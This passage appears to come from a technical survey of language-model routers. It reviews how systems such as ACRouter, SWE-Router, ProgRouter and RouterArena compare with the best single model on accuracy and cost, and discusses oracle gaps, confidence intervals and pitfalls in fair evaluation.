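The agentic tasks were much harder for routers that couldn't learn during the test. Five of them scored between 9% and 21%, well below random choice. They had learned from short tasks, on which cheap models often do well, but those models did badly on long tasks. Qwen3-Max, for example, was excellent at writing tests but solved only 8.9% of the agentic tasks. A version of RouteLLM also scored 8.9% at almost the same cost, which suggests it sent nearly every task to Qwen3-Max. ACRouter scored highest of all the routers, at 62.50%, followed by a small language model trained for routing, at 55.36%.

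### The later run of GPT-5.4

In the main comparison, ACRouter also solved more of the agentic tasks than Opus, the strongest single model (62.50% against 57.14%). But an appendix reports a later run in which GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.00% for $41.04, less than ACRouter cost. GPT-5.4 was one of the eight models in ACRouter's pool, so a router that always chose it would have done better than ACRouter.

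This overturns the claim that ACRouter beats the best single model on agentic tasks. It doesn't show how well ACRouter would do with the newer results, because Zhou and colleagues updated only GPT-5.4's own score, without rerunning the routers or recalculating the oracle. If GPT-5.4 had improved between the two runs, ACRouter might have learned to choose it more often. The oracle's 75.89% is also out of date, since it is less than one point above GPT-5.4's new score.

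The number of agentic tasks is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues give it as 176, but Opus's score of 57.14% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 176. The original scores and the regret totals both fit 112 tasks, of which Opus solved 64 and ACRouter 70. GPT-5.4 solved 132 of 176, so its result may come from a larger set. The 12.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and ACRouter is therefore uncertain. If the sets do differ, GPT-5.4's cost advantage would be even larger, at about 23 cents a task compared with 47 cents for ACRouter.

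### Changing models after a few steps

ACRouter changes models only between tasks. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change models once during a task, because a bug report often doesn't show how hard the bug is to fix. Of two similar reports, one may need a one-line correction and the other a change to several files, and the difference appears only when someone looks at the code.

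A cheap model begins the task and works for one to four turns. In each turn it reasons, takes an action such as opening a file or running a test, and receives the result. A second, smaller model reads this record and estimates the chance that the cheap model will succeed. If the chance is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise a strong model starts again from the original bug report, without the cheap model's work, which might lead it into the same mistakes.

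Son and colleagues prove that the extra information can never make the best possible decision worse. The proof assumes perfect estimates and leaves out the cost of the first few turns, so it doesn't guarantee that a real router will benefit.

In the experiments, the strong model was Gemini 3 Pro and the cheap one was either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had these results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-Bench:

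| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | $16.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | $22.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | $391.30 |

Son and colleagues plotted the share of tasks solved against cost for every possible threshold. They scaled both axes so that the cheap model sits at 0 and the strong model at 1, then measured the area under the curve. A straight line between the two models has an area of 0.5, although Son and colleagues report it as 0. With DeepSeek, SWE-Router's area was 0.78 after two turns and 0.63 when it read only the bug report. With GPT-5-mini, SWE-Router's area was about 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the best router that read only the report.

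These results come from only 100 tasks, because the other 400 were part of the training data. Gemini solved 8% more of the full set than DeepSeek, which would be about eight tasks in 100. With a difference that small, two or three lucky choices could change the area noticeably. Reading the first turns also didn't make the predictions of success more accurate. For DeepSeek, the system ranked a task the model would solve above one it wouldn't about 60% of the time after reading the first turns, and 62% of the time using the bug report alone. This makes the large apparent improvement in routing hard to explain.

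The gain also disappeared on a second set of tasks, SWE-smith, which used different software projects for training and testing. With GPT-5-mini, SWE-Router's area was between 0.48 and 0.55, while the version that read only the report scored 0.63. With DeepSeek, reading the first turns made almost no difference. Son and colleagues attribute this to differences between the projects.

The SWE-Router paper doesn't compare its method with an ordinary cascade, which lets the cheap model finish before checking its work. A complete attempt by DeepSeek costs about 6% as much as one by Gemini, so stopping it early saves little money. A finished attempt would give the checker a complete program to examine and run. Stopping early would be more useful when the cheap model is slow or costs nearly as much as the strong one.

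### Choosing a model at every step

ProgRouter (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) can change models at every step. A coordinating model divides the task into smaller jobs and decides what kind of worker should act next, such as a programmer or a critic. ProgRouter then picks the language model that will do that job.

ProgRouter first estimates how far the work has come, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends mainly on whether the current state is invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. It is then adjusted for the share of subtasks finished, whether recent steps have helped, and how much the last step changed.

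Next it predicts how much progress each model would make. The value of choosing a model is

value = V × (1 − progress so far) × predicted gain,

where V sets the importance of quality compared with cost. Suppose a strong model would add 0.3 to the progress score. When the task is 20% complete, that gain is worth 0.24V. When a task is 70% complete, it is worth only 0.09V, so a cheaper model is more likely to win. ProgRouter subtracts penalties for time and energy, which grow as the task uses up its budget, and picks the model with the highest total. It starts with random choices and learns to predict progress from their results. The reported scores cover only the tasks after this learning period.

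Li and colleagues measured the energy used by the graphics processor. They set an average limit of 4,800 joules per task on HumanEval Plus, which adds tests to HumanEval, and 4,500 on MBPP.

| Policy | HumanEval Plus | Energy (joules) | MBPP | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgRouter | 93.0% | 4,796 | 79.4% | 3,376 |
| MasRouter | 90.9% | 4,483 | 67.8% | 3,700 |
| CASCADIA | 84.8% | 4,658 | 78.5% | 3,857 |
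| Qwen 3.5 35B alone | 97.1% | 5,443 | 93.9% | 4,804 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B alone | 19.1% | 5,952 | 8.0% | 5,571 |

ProgRouter solved more tasks than the other routers within both limits. MasRouter chooses its models before the work starts, while CASCADIA begins with a small model and moves to larger ones when progress stalls. Some of ProgRouter's leads are small, at most three or four tasks over MasRouter on HumanEval Plus and at most two over CASCADIA on MBPP.

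The best single model, Qwen 3.5 35B, did better than all of them, but it exceeded the energy limit by 13% on HumanEval Plus and 7% on MBPP. Li and colleagues chose the limits themselves, and slightly higher ones would have made the single model the obvious choice. On MBPP, ProgRouter used 30% less energy than Qwen 3.5 35B, but its accuracy was 14.5 points lower.

The smallest model used more energy than the largest Qwen model because it failed so often that the system had to repeat steps. A simpler version of ProgRouter, which always picked the model with the most predicted progress per unit of cost, had the same problem. It solved only 17.7% of the HumanEval Plus tasks and used 7,797 joules per task, because it kept choosing low-cost models that made too little progress and the work stalled.

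On maths problems, routing saved much more energy. Gemma 4 31B alone solved 92.2% of a sample from MATH-500 but used 26,276 joules per task, while ProgRouter solved 84.3% with 6,112. CASCADIA solved 87.8% with 6,875 joules, within the limit of 7,000.

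## How can a router be compared fairly with the best single model?

Some of the routers' leads in the previous section depended on how the researchers set up the comparison. PerfOrch could make 30 attempts at a problem while a single model made one, and ACRouter fell behind GPT-5.4 when the ACRouter team reran GPT-5.4. A fair comparison takes the single model from the router's pool, uses the same queries and number of attempts for both, and counts every cost for both.

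### The pool, the queries and the costs

The best single model has to come from the router's own pool. Otherwise the result may show only that one side had better models. Comparisons between routers have the same problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, RouteLLM, Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT chose only between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, while Avengers-Pro chose among all 13 leading models. Any difference between Avengers-Pro's scores and the others' could come from the method or from the 11 extra models.

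The router and the single model also have to answer the same queries, and the result depends on how their scores are averaged. Li and colleagues calculate accuracy on each benchmark and then average across benchmarks. The AIME set has 60 questions and SimpleQA has 4,326, so one AIME question counts as much as about 72 SimpleQA questions. To reduce the effect of luck, they repeat each test on five random splits of the queries, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

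The total cost should include the cost of running the router. In the ten-query example, the rule that sends coding to Large and maths to Middle costs 70 cents, compared with 100 cents for Large alone. If identifying each query's subject cost half a cent, the total would rise to 75 cents and the saving would fall from 30% to 25%.

Li and colleagues count only the cost of the models' answers and describe the cost of running RouteLLM itself as negligible. RouteLLM's network has only about 460,000 parameters, but every query first passes through an embedding model with 7 billion. Ignoring the router's cost is harder to justify for MODEL-SAT, which has about 14 billion parameters and chooses among models half its size.

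Running all three models on the ten profiling queries cost 150 cents. The rule saves 3 cents a query compared with Large, so it would have to handle 50 more queries to recover that cost. A buyer would pay some of that cost even without a router, because finding the best single model also requires test results.

Price does not account for response time. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Thinking and GLM-4.6 had similar accuracy and cost, but Li and colleagues estimate response times of 262 seconds for Qwen3-Thinking and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6.

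### How many attempts each side gets

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the oracle in effect gets one try per model, while a router normally gets one try in total. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two. Let p(*i*, *m*) be the chance that model *m* answers query *i* correctly. A router that commits to one model can do no better than

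one-model ceiling = max p(*i*, *m*),

where the maximum runs over the models in the pool. If the models succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is

any-correct oracle = 1 − Π (1 − p(*i*, *m*)),

where Π means multiplying over all the models. For two models that each succeed half the time, the ceiling is 50% and the oracle gets 75%. No router could win the other 25 points by choosing better, because they come from having a second try.

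Chen measured the difference using 30 answers per query from each of 11 open models. The oracle exceeded the one-model ceiling by 0.37 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.54 on MATH-500 and 5.10 on GPQA.

The difference was smaller with stronger models. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) tested three models on MATH-500, two of them strong at reasoning. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano had the highest accuracy, at 96.1%. The one-model ceiling was 97.4%, and the any-correct oracle reached 98.0%. Calling Nano three times and keeping any correct answer also gave 98.0%, so using three different models did no better than giving Nano three attempts. If the outcome matrix had contained only one answer per model, the oracle's accuracy could have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers were included.

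Estimates of the one-model ceiling are too high when they rest on a few answers per query, because the model with the best record on a query may just have been lucky. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) took ten answers per query from each of 21 models and found that this error inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. After they corrected for it, an oracle limited to one model per query averaged 88.8% over 16 benchmarks, while the best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, so luck doesn't explain the whole gap. The correction is itself an estimate, since ten answers are too few to measure each model's chance of success precisely. Most of the team works at Martian, which sells a router.

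Cascades, ensembles and orchestrators often make several attempts, so a fair comparison gives the single model as many attempts and the same checker.

### Measures of accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues compare routers with the best single model using two main measures. Each measure uses whichever of the router's settings suits it best:

accuracy gain = (router's highest average accuracy / best single model's average accuracy) − 1

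cost saving = 1 − (cost of the router's cheapest setting that is at least as accurate as the best single model / cost of the best single model).

In the ten-query example, the rule gets 9 right and Large gets 8, so the relative accuracy gain is 9/8 − 1 = 12.5%, and the absolute gain is 10 percentage points. The cost saving is 1 − 70/100 = 30%. The rule also halves the oracle gap, from 20 percentage points for Large to 10 for the rule.

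Suppose the router has another setting that sends maths to Small instead of Middle. With this setting, the router gets 8 right for 55 cents, so the cost saving rises to 45%. Someone could then advertise the router as giving a 12.5% accuracy gain and a 45% saving, although no single setting achieves both.

For their pool of small models, Li and colleagues calculate the relative gain on each benchmark and average the gains. In the example, the rule gains nothing in coding and 33% in maths, for an average of 16.7%. The answers are the same as before, but this method gives more weight to subjects where the single model is weak.

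Another way to compare options is to discard any that another option beats on accuracy or cost while at least matching it on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier.

| Option | Correct | Cost | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small for everything | 6 | 10 cents | Yes |
| Coding to Small, maths to Middle | 7 | 25 cents | Yes |
| Middle for everything | 7 | 40 cents | No |
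| Coding to Large, maths to Small | 8 | 55 cents | Yes |
| Coding to Large, maths to Middle | 9 | 70 cents | Yes |
| Large for everything | 8 | 100 cents | No |

Li and colleagues measure how far a router is from the frontier. They put accuracy and cost on a common scale. For each of the router's settings, they add the differences in accuracy and cost from the nearest frontier option, then average these sums over all the settings. If the scale runs from 0 for the lowest value of each measure in the table to 1 for the highest, Large's distance is 0.5, because the nearest frontier option has the same accuracy and costs 45 cents less, half of the 90-cent range.

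These measures have two weaknesses. The frontier consists of whatever options are in the comparison, so adding one good router makes the others look worse. Li and colleagues also pick each router's best setting from the test results, which gives routers with more settings more chances to score well by luck. Avengers-Pro had 101 settings, GraphRouter had three and RouteLLM had one. Choosing the setting on separate queries would remove this advantage.

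*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) also measures a router across all its settings, by plotting accuracy against cost and taking the average height of the curve. The three settings in the table that split coding from maths average 78.3%. Dropping the cheapest one raises the average to 85%, even though it makes the router less useful. The average height is therefore comparable only between routers that cover the same range of costs.

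### Testing on new queries

The example's figures are too optimistic, because the same ten queries were used to choose the rule and to score it. A simple correction is to hold out one query, choose the best model for its subject from the remaining queries, and see whether that model gets the held-out query right. Repeating this for every query gives a fairer score. If ties go to the cheaper model, coding queries always go to Large, which gets all five right. Maths goes less well:

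| Query held out | Small, other four | Middle, other four | Large, other four | Model chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 right | 3 right | 2 right | Middle | right |
| 7 | 2 right | 3 right | 2 right | Middle | right |
| 8 | 3 right | 3 right | 2 right | Small | wrong |
| 9 | 3 right | 3 right | 3 right | Small | wrong |
| 10 | 2 right | 4 right | 3 right | Middle | wrong |

The router now gets 7 of 10, one fewer than Large, so its earlier 12.5% gain becomes a 12.5% loss. If ties go to the more expensive model instead, the router gets 8 and only matches Large.

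But Large was also chosen by looking at all ten queries. If the single model is chosen in the same way as the router, with ties going to the cheaper model, it gets 6 of 10 right. This is because Middle and Large tie when query 4 or 5 is held out, and Middle gets both of those queries wrong. If ties go to the more expensive model, the choice is always Large, which gets 8. The router therefore wins 7 to 6 or draws 8 to 8 depending on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and ten queries are too few to show whether it is better than the best single model.

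### Naming the best single model

Larger tests have a milder version of this problem. Suppose two models would each get 70% of queries right in the long run, and their mistakes are independent. On a test of 100 queries, the higher of their two scores will average about 72.6%, which overestimates the "best" model's accuracy by about 2.6 points. This overestimate grows with more models and shrinks with more queries.

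Choosing the best single model in hindsight tends to make the baseline look too strong and routing look less useful. Shihab and colleagues prove that the measured oracle gap of the best single model is, on average, no larger than the true gap.

An ordinary confidence interval can still mislead, because it is calculated as if the researchers had named the winning model before the test. A different model might have won on another sample, and the interval doesn't account for this uncertainty about which model is best.

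One remedy is to choose the best model on one half of the queries and compare it with the router or the oracle on the other half. Another is to use all the queries and widen the interval to allow for every model that might be best. Shihab's team tried both in a pilot with four models and 150 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The ordinary 95% interval for the oracle gap ran from 5.3 to 15.3 points. The widened interval ran from 0 to 22.5, so the true gap could be zero. Splitting the queries gave an interval from 6.6 to 23.2. Splitting is often more practical, although it measures the gap from the chosen model, which may not be the true best.

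### What an oracle, an ideal router and a trained router can gain

Shihab and colleagues separate the oracle gap from what a router could gain using only the information available before any model answers. They define three gains, each measured from the accuracy of the best single model:

- **The oracle's gain** is the best single model's oracle gap.
- **The ideal router's gain** is what a router would achieve if it knew each model's exact chance of success given the available information, such as the query's text or subject.
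- **The trained router's gain** is what an actual router achieves on new queries.

The ideal router's gain over the best single model can't be negative, because the router could always choose that model. It also can't exceed the oracle's gain. A trained router can do worse than the best single model if it learns inaccurate quality estimates from its profiling set.

In the ten-query example, the oracle gains 20 points over Large. If the ten queries were typical of all queries, a router given only the subject could gain at most 10 points. The router that chose without access to the held-out query lost 10 points when ties went to the cheaper model.

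A large oracle gap can exist even if the query contains no clue about which model will succeed. A trained router may also fail because it missed a clue that a better router would find. With a simple signal such as a subject label, researchers can bound the ideal router's gain by measuring each model's accuracy under each label. They can't do this for the full text, because almost every query is worded differently.

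### How the confidence intervals work

To allow for uncertainty about the best model, Shihab and colleagues calculate a range of plausible accuracies for the oracle and another for each single model. They then combine the least favourable ends:

lower limit of the oracle gap = lowest plausible oracle accuracy − highest plausible accuracy of any single model.

A negative result is set to zero. The upper limit uses the opposite ends of the ranges. Each range is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, so that all of them contain their true values at once at least 95% of the time.

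On 300 ARC-Challenge questions, the oracle scored 97.0% and the best single model scored 87.3%, a gap of 9.7 points. The plausible range for the oracle goes down to about 94.0%, and the range for the best model goes up to about 92.4%, so the lower limit of the gap is 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 points using an ordinary interval.

### Results for eight small models

The main experiment used eight open models from six families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The strongest router was a small language model trained to predict each of the eight models' chances of success.

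| Benchmark | Questions | Best single model | Oracle gap (95% interval) | Best router's gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 87.3% | 9.7 points (1.6 to 18.1) | 1.4 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 65.7% | 28.0 points (16.2 to 39.3) | 2.6 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 66.0% | 20.0 points (4.1 to 35.6) | 1.5 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 300 | 60.7% | 30.7 points (18.1 to 42.6) | 2.3 points | 7.6% |

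The oracle gap was above zero on all four benchmarks, even after allowing for uncertainty about the best model. The router closed only a small part of this gap, gaining four correct answers on ARC-Challenge, eight on HellaSwag, three on GSM8K and seven on MMLU.

Shihab and colleagues also calculated an interval for the gain of the best of 11 policies. Eight of these each sent every query to a single model, and the other three were routers, including the strongest one. The lower limit was zero on every benchmark, so the data don't establish that any of the three routers beats the best single model. But the upper limits ranged from 12.2 to 20.9 points, so the data don't rule out a large gain either. The result is better described as inconclusive, although Shihab and colleagues present it as a strong negative result.

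The evidence is firmer that none of the 11 policies came close to the oracle. The remaining gap was at least 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 3.2 on GSM8K, 13.9 on HellaSwag and 17.5 on MMLU.

A router may be unable to close much of that gap. ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests with four options per question. If eight models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% of the questions. The real models mostly do better than guessing and often share mistakes, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But the weakest, TinyLlama, scored 24% on ARC-Challenge, which is no better than chance. The oracle gets credit for each of TinyLlama's lucky guesses, and a router can't predict them. GSM8K is less open to this problem because its answers are numbers.

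The samples were also too small to detect the gains in question. A more sensitive test uses only the queries on which the router and the single model have different results. If they differ on 10% of queries, a gain of 2 points becomes statistically distinguishable from zero at about 960 queries. Larger effects can be detected with fewer queries. Shihab and colleagues ran all eight models on GSM8K and kept the most confident answer. This corrected 16 of the best single model's mistakes but lost 39 of its correct answers, a statistically significant loss.

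The results also provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than any of these eight, or about coding, which none of the four benchmarks tests. Shihab and colleagues built their own versions of the published routers, so the original systems might perform differently.

### Asking users instead of checking answers

All the measures so far treat an answer as either right or wrong, which suits a maths problem or a program with good tests. But two explanations of the same bug can both be correct while one is much more useful to the person who asked. Lai, Hu and Ye built RouteJudge, a public website that compares routers by what users prefer.

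A user submits a query and sets a limit on its cost. Nineteen routers each choose a model that fits the limit, and the two models with the most votes answer the query. The user sees both answers without the models' names, costs or response times, and can prefer one, call a tie or reject both. Routers that chose the preferred model get 1 point, and those that chose the other get 0. If the user calls a tie, routers that chose either model get half a point. If the user rejects both answers, those routers get 0. Routers that chose any other model get no score for that query.

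By June 8, 2026, the site had collected 109 votes. One version of IRT-Router, NIRT, won 80% of its comparisons that had a clear winner, while the other, MIRT, won 36%. Hybrid LLM won 18%. Lai and colleagues caution that these results are early, and each percentage is probably based on very few comparisons. One router's win rate of 39.13%, for example, would result from 9 wins in 23 comparisons.

The voting system is also biased towards popular choices. In the ten-query example, only Small solves query 10. If one router chose Small while the others split between Middle and Large, the user would see two wrong answers, and the router that chose correctly would get no credit. The site therefore can't reward the unusual choices a router must make to get closer to the oracle.

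RouteJudge compares routers only with each other. None of its 19 routers always uses the same model, so a router could top the ranking and still do worse than the best single model. The site could easily fix this by adding, for each model, a "router" that always chooses that model.

For most coding and reasoning queries, user preferences can't replace a check of correctness, because a user may prefer a clear explanation without noticing that it is wrong. The language model judge in Garg and Sagtani's study made a similar error when it gave full marks to some wrong medical answers. Votes are more informative when several answers are acceptable, or when the user can run the code before voting.

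## Do routers beat the best single model on shared benchmarks?

On shared benchmarks, the best routers beat the best single model by a few percentage points or match it at a lower price, but several well-known routers do worse. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMRouterBench*, which compares routers with the best single model from one fixed pool.

### Twenty small models

In January 2026, Li and colleagues published tests of ten routing methods, nine from research papers and one commercial, on 21 datasets and 33 models. One pool has 20 small models from 2024 and 2025, tested on 15 datasets. The other has 13 leading models, tested on ten datasets, four of which were also used for the small models.

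These are the average accuracies for the small models, on queries held out from training:

| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, the best single model | 68.01% |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% |
| Avengers | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% |
| Oracle | 91.64% |

Four of the five routers beat Qwen3-8B, by 2.3 to 3.9 points. Avengers, a clustering router that trains no neural network of its own, scored highest and closed about 17% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the oracle. Several members of the team also built Avengers, but MODEL-SAT, built by other researchers, scored almost the same.

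RouterDC trains a network to place each query's embedding close to the embeddings of the models that answer it well. It scored 6.7 points below Qwen3-8B used alone. The gap was wider on MathBench, a set of maths questions, where RouterDC scored 57.8% and Qwen3-8B scored 92.9%.

Two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, probably account for more than half of Avengers' lead. Avengers scored 76.0% on MBPP and 75.2% on HumanEval, while Qwen3-8B scored 54.7% and 62.2% on the full versions of these datasets. On LiveCodeBench, Avengers scored about two points lower than Qwen3-8B, the strongest single model on that benchmark.

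### Thirteen leading models

The larger models all date from 2025. GPT-5 was the best of them, and the routers had these results on the held-out queries:

| Policy | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 85.66% | $23.04 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.16% | $126.26 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.58% | $123.62 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.79% | $150.32 |
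| RouteLLM | 67.67% | $111.26 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.21% | $87.34 |
| GPT-5 alone | 65.96% | $125.60 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.71% | $59.15 |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.56% | $18.65 |
| Random choice | 53.45% | $52.17 |

Avengers-Pro's 2.6-point lead over GPT-5 is a relative gain of 4%. Another setting, slightly cheaper than the one in the table, matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost.

About 70% of the accuracy gain came from SWE-Bench, where Avengers-Pro solved 35.2% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 16.7%. Without SWE-Bench, the router's lead would average about 0.9 points. GPT-5's low score may also be due more to how it was tested than to the model itself. In Son and colleagues' experiments, the smaller GPT-5-mini solved 55.6% of a curated set of SWE-Bench tasks when it could open files and run tests. A buyer who gives GPT-5 the same tools might benefit much less from routing.

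The leads of GraphRouter and RouteLLM are also doubtful because they come mostly from Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests graded by a language model, where the routers' answers may have received more generous grades. On the other nine datasets, GraphRouter's cheapest setting had almost the same cost and scores as Qwen3-235B, so it evidently sent that model nearly everything. But it scored 85.1% on Arena-Hard, while Qwen3-235B alone scored 74.2%. Nearly identical choices shouldn't produce an 11-point difference. Without Arena-Hard, GraphRouter's lead over GPT-5 falls from 1.8 points to 0.2 and RouteLLM's from 1.7 to 0.7, while Avengers-Pro's falls only to about 2.2.

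FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM saved money but scored 6 to 8 points below GPT-5. At one setting, Avengers-Pro matched FrugalGPT's accuracy for $11.13, less than a fifth of FrugalGPT's cost. But FrugalGPT had only two models to choose from, so the comparison doesn't show that its method is worse.

Even a simple nearest-neighbour router gained 5.8 points when Varshney's team at NVIDIA tested it on 11 leading models from the same data. The choice of models and queries therefore evidently matters as much as the routing method.

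### OpenRouter's automatic router

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, offers a router that picks a model automatically. In Li and colleagues' test, this router averaged 49.67%, which is 24.7% lower than GPT-5 in relative terms. The router's average covers only nine datasets because it had no score on τ²-bench, which requires tool calls. GPT-5 averaged 65.6% on the same nine, so the router scored 24.2% lower on those.

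OpenRouter's router used its own pool of models, which customers could not change. On December 1, 2025, the pool had 28 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and older models such as Llama 3.1, but no Qwen models. The result therefore isn't a fair comparison between OpenRouter's routing method and Avengers-Pro's.

OpenRouter's router could have sent every query to GPT-5, so its different pool doesn't explain why it did worse than GPT-5. It cost 23% less than GPT-5 on the nine datasets, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also in its pool, would have done just as well for less, averaging 49.7% for about $31 compared with the router's $82.

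### RouterArena's leaderboard

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that ranks complete routing systems, including commercial ones. Developers submit their router's choices for 8,400 queries from 23 datasets. The queries cover 44 categories based on the Dewey Decimal library classification. According to LiteLLM, a vendor of routing software, about 74% of the queries are multiple choice, so the leaderboard is only weak evidence of how well routers choose models for writing code.

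The team measured each query's difficulty by how many of 42 models answered it correctly, calling it easy if at least 20 did and hard if no more than four did. Many routers answered fewer than 10% of the hard queries correctly. Most answered over 89% of the easy ones correctly, so on easy queries routers can improve mainly by lowering the price.

The ranking combines accuracy with cost. If A is the accuracy and c is the cost in dollars per 1,000 queries, then

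cost score C = log₂(200 / c) / log₂(200 / 0.0044)

arena score = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C).

The two constants are the costs of the most expensive and cheapest models, so C runs from 0 to 1. Each doubling of cost lowers C by the same amount. GPT-5 has an accuracy of 0.7396 and costs $10.02, which gives C = 0.28 and an arena score of 0.643, or 64.3 on the leaderboard's 0-to-100 scale.

RouterArena listed 19 systems in early June 2026:

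| Rank | System | Arena score | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sqwish Router | 75.27 | 76.40% | $0.18 |
| 2 | Weave Router | 72.82 | 76.32% | $0.94 |
| 3 | OrcaRouter-Adaptive | 72.08 | 75.54% | $1.00 |
| 4 | Azure Model Router | 71.87 | 72.82% | $0.22 |
| 5 | R2-Router | 71.60 | 71.23% | $0.06 |
| 10 | GPT-5 | 64.32 | 73.96% | $10.02 |
| 18 | RouteLLM | 48.07 | 47.04% | $0.27 |
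| 19 | RouterDC | 33.75 | 32.01% | $0.07 |

Sqwish was 2.4 points more accurate than GPT-5 and cost about one fifty-sixth as much. Only Weave and OrcaRouter were also more accurate than GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the leading routers joined the leaderboard in 2026, so they may have had newer and cheaper models to choose from.

The RouterArena leaderboard has no entries that use one model for every query, so it can't show whether Sqwish beats the best model in its own pool. The closest is GPT-5, which RouterArena counts as a router because OpenAI's GPT-5 family has one built in. A hypothetical single model with 70% accuracy at a cost of 10 cents per 1,000 queries would score about 70.1, enough for sixth place.

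The team compared each of the 12 systems in the original paper with the best single model in its pool. Most had about the same accuracy and cost as that model, which suggests that they used it too often. CARROT and vLLM-SR, a router that sorts queries into categories, cost about 35% less than their best models and lost under 2% of the accuracy. NIRT, a version of IRT-Router, matched its best model's accuracy but cost 3.78 times as much.

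RouterDC could choose from only seven small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3, so its last place doesn't show that it chose badly.

Rankings also change quickly. R2-Router ranked first on RouterArena earlier in 2026 but had fallen to fifth by June with the same score. The score of Azure's router rose from 66.66 to 71.87 as its accuracy improved and its cost fell by more than half.

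### The LLMRouter comparison

Feng, Yu and colleagues (*LLMRouter*, 2026) released software for more than 16 routers in August, along with a benchmark called xRouteBench. The project's pool has 18 open models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, with 7 to 671 billion parameters. *LLMRouter* is separate from NVIDIA's similarly named *LLM Router*.

The main comparison uses seven test sets. One is a mixture of 3,729 general questions, including maths and coding, and the others test memory of long conversations, images, video and data over time. A separate model first turns the images and videos into written descriptions, so every model in the pool receives the same text. These are some of the results when only accuracy counts:

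| Policy | General questions | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 57.55% | 37.94% |
| Always the largest model | 70.29% | 38.72% |
| GraphRouter | 80.54% | 45.46% |
| SVMRouter | 74.21% | 45.10% |
| EloRouter | 64.15% | 44.68% |
| RouterDC | 80.56% | 36.32% |
| Router-R1 | 35.64% | 22.30% |

Feng and colleagues report that learned routers improved on the strongest fixed model by 14.6%, but that figure is RouterDC's gain over the largest model on the general questions only. On average across all seven sets, RouterDC did worse than always using the smallest model.

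The average is a poor guide because it weights every test set equally. The video set has only 27 questions, so each video question counts as much as 138 general questions.

The more serious problem is that neither fixed policy is necessarily the best single model. The smallest model beat the largest on four of the seven sets, so the largest model isn't always the best. EloRouter may be a better baseline because it gives each model an overall rating and ignores the query, so it should pick the same model every time, at least within a test set. It came within 0.8 points of GraphRouter's average and beat GraphRouter on the average of the six smaller sets. On the general questions, GraphRouter beat both EloRouter and the largest model by more than 10 points, which is better evidence for routing. Even there, one of the 16 other models might have done better than the largest.

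A small test with fifteen real users, who compared pairs of answers on Slack, had a similar result. In the held-out conversations, EloRouter's choices matched their preferences 82.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for always choosing the largest model. The best router, which also used information about each person, matched them 83.1% of the time.

### Why Router-R1 scored so low

Router-R1 averaged 22.3%, far below the average from always using the smallest model in the pool. In this test, it used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to split each query into parts for other models and combine their answers over several rounds. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was smaller than any model in the pool, so it could lose a large model's good answer when writing the final response.

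Two other multi-round systems used the same 3-billion-parameter model and also averaged 22% to 23%. They scored only 13% to 14% on the general questions, compared with Router-R1's 35.6%, so Router-R1's training seems to have helped. Feng and colleagues ran Router-R1 in a single configuration and did not try a stronger coordinating model, so the result is good evidence against using such a weak coordinator but little evidence about the design with a stronger one. Some of the same researchers created Router-R1, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

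Routing worked better when the team used it inside systems of several agents, choosing a model separately for each agent. Six of the seven routers scored higher than always using the largest model, which averaged 71.5% across five ways of organising the agents. The best, a matrix factorisation router, averaged 76.5%, although it had scored below the largest model on the general questions. GraphRouter, which had done well on those questions, was the only router to score below the largest model here, averaging 69.2%. A router's rank in one setting therefore does not reliably predict its rank in another.

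### When routing is worth it

Routing improves accuracy most when several models have similar overall strength but lead in different subjects. Qwen3-8B was the best small model overall but led on at most three of the 15 datasets it was tested on, while GPT-5 led on seven of ten. Choosing the best model for each dataset would have improved on Qwen3-8B by 5.1 points and on GPT-5 by 3.2 points.

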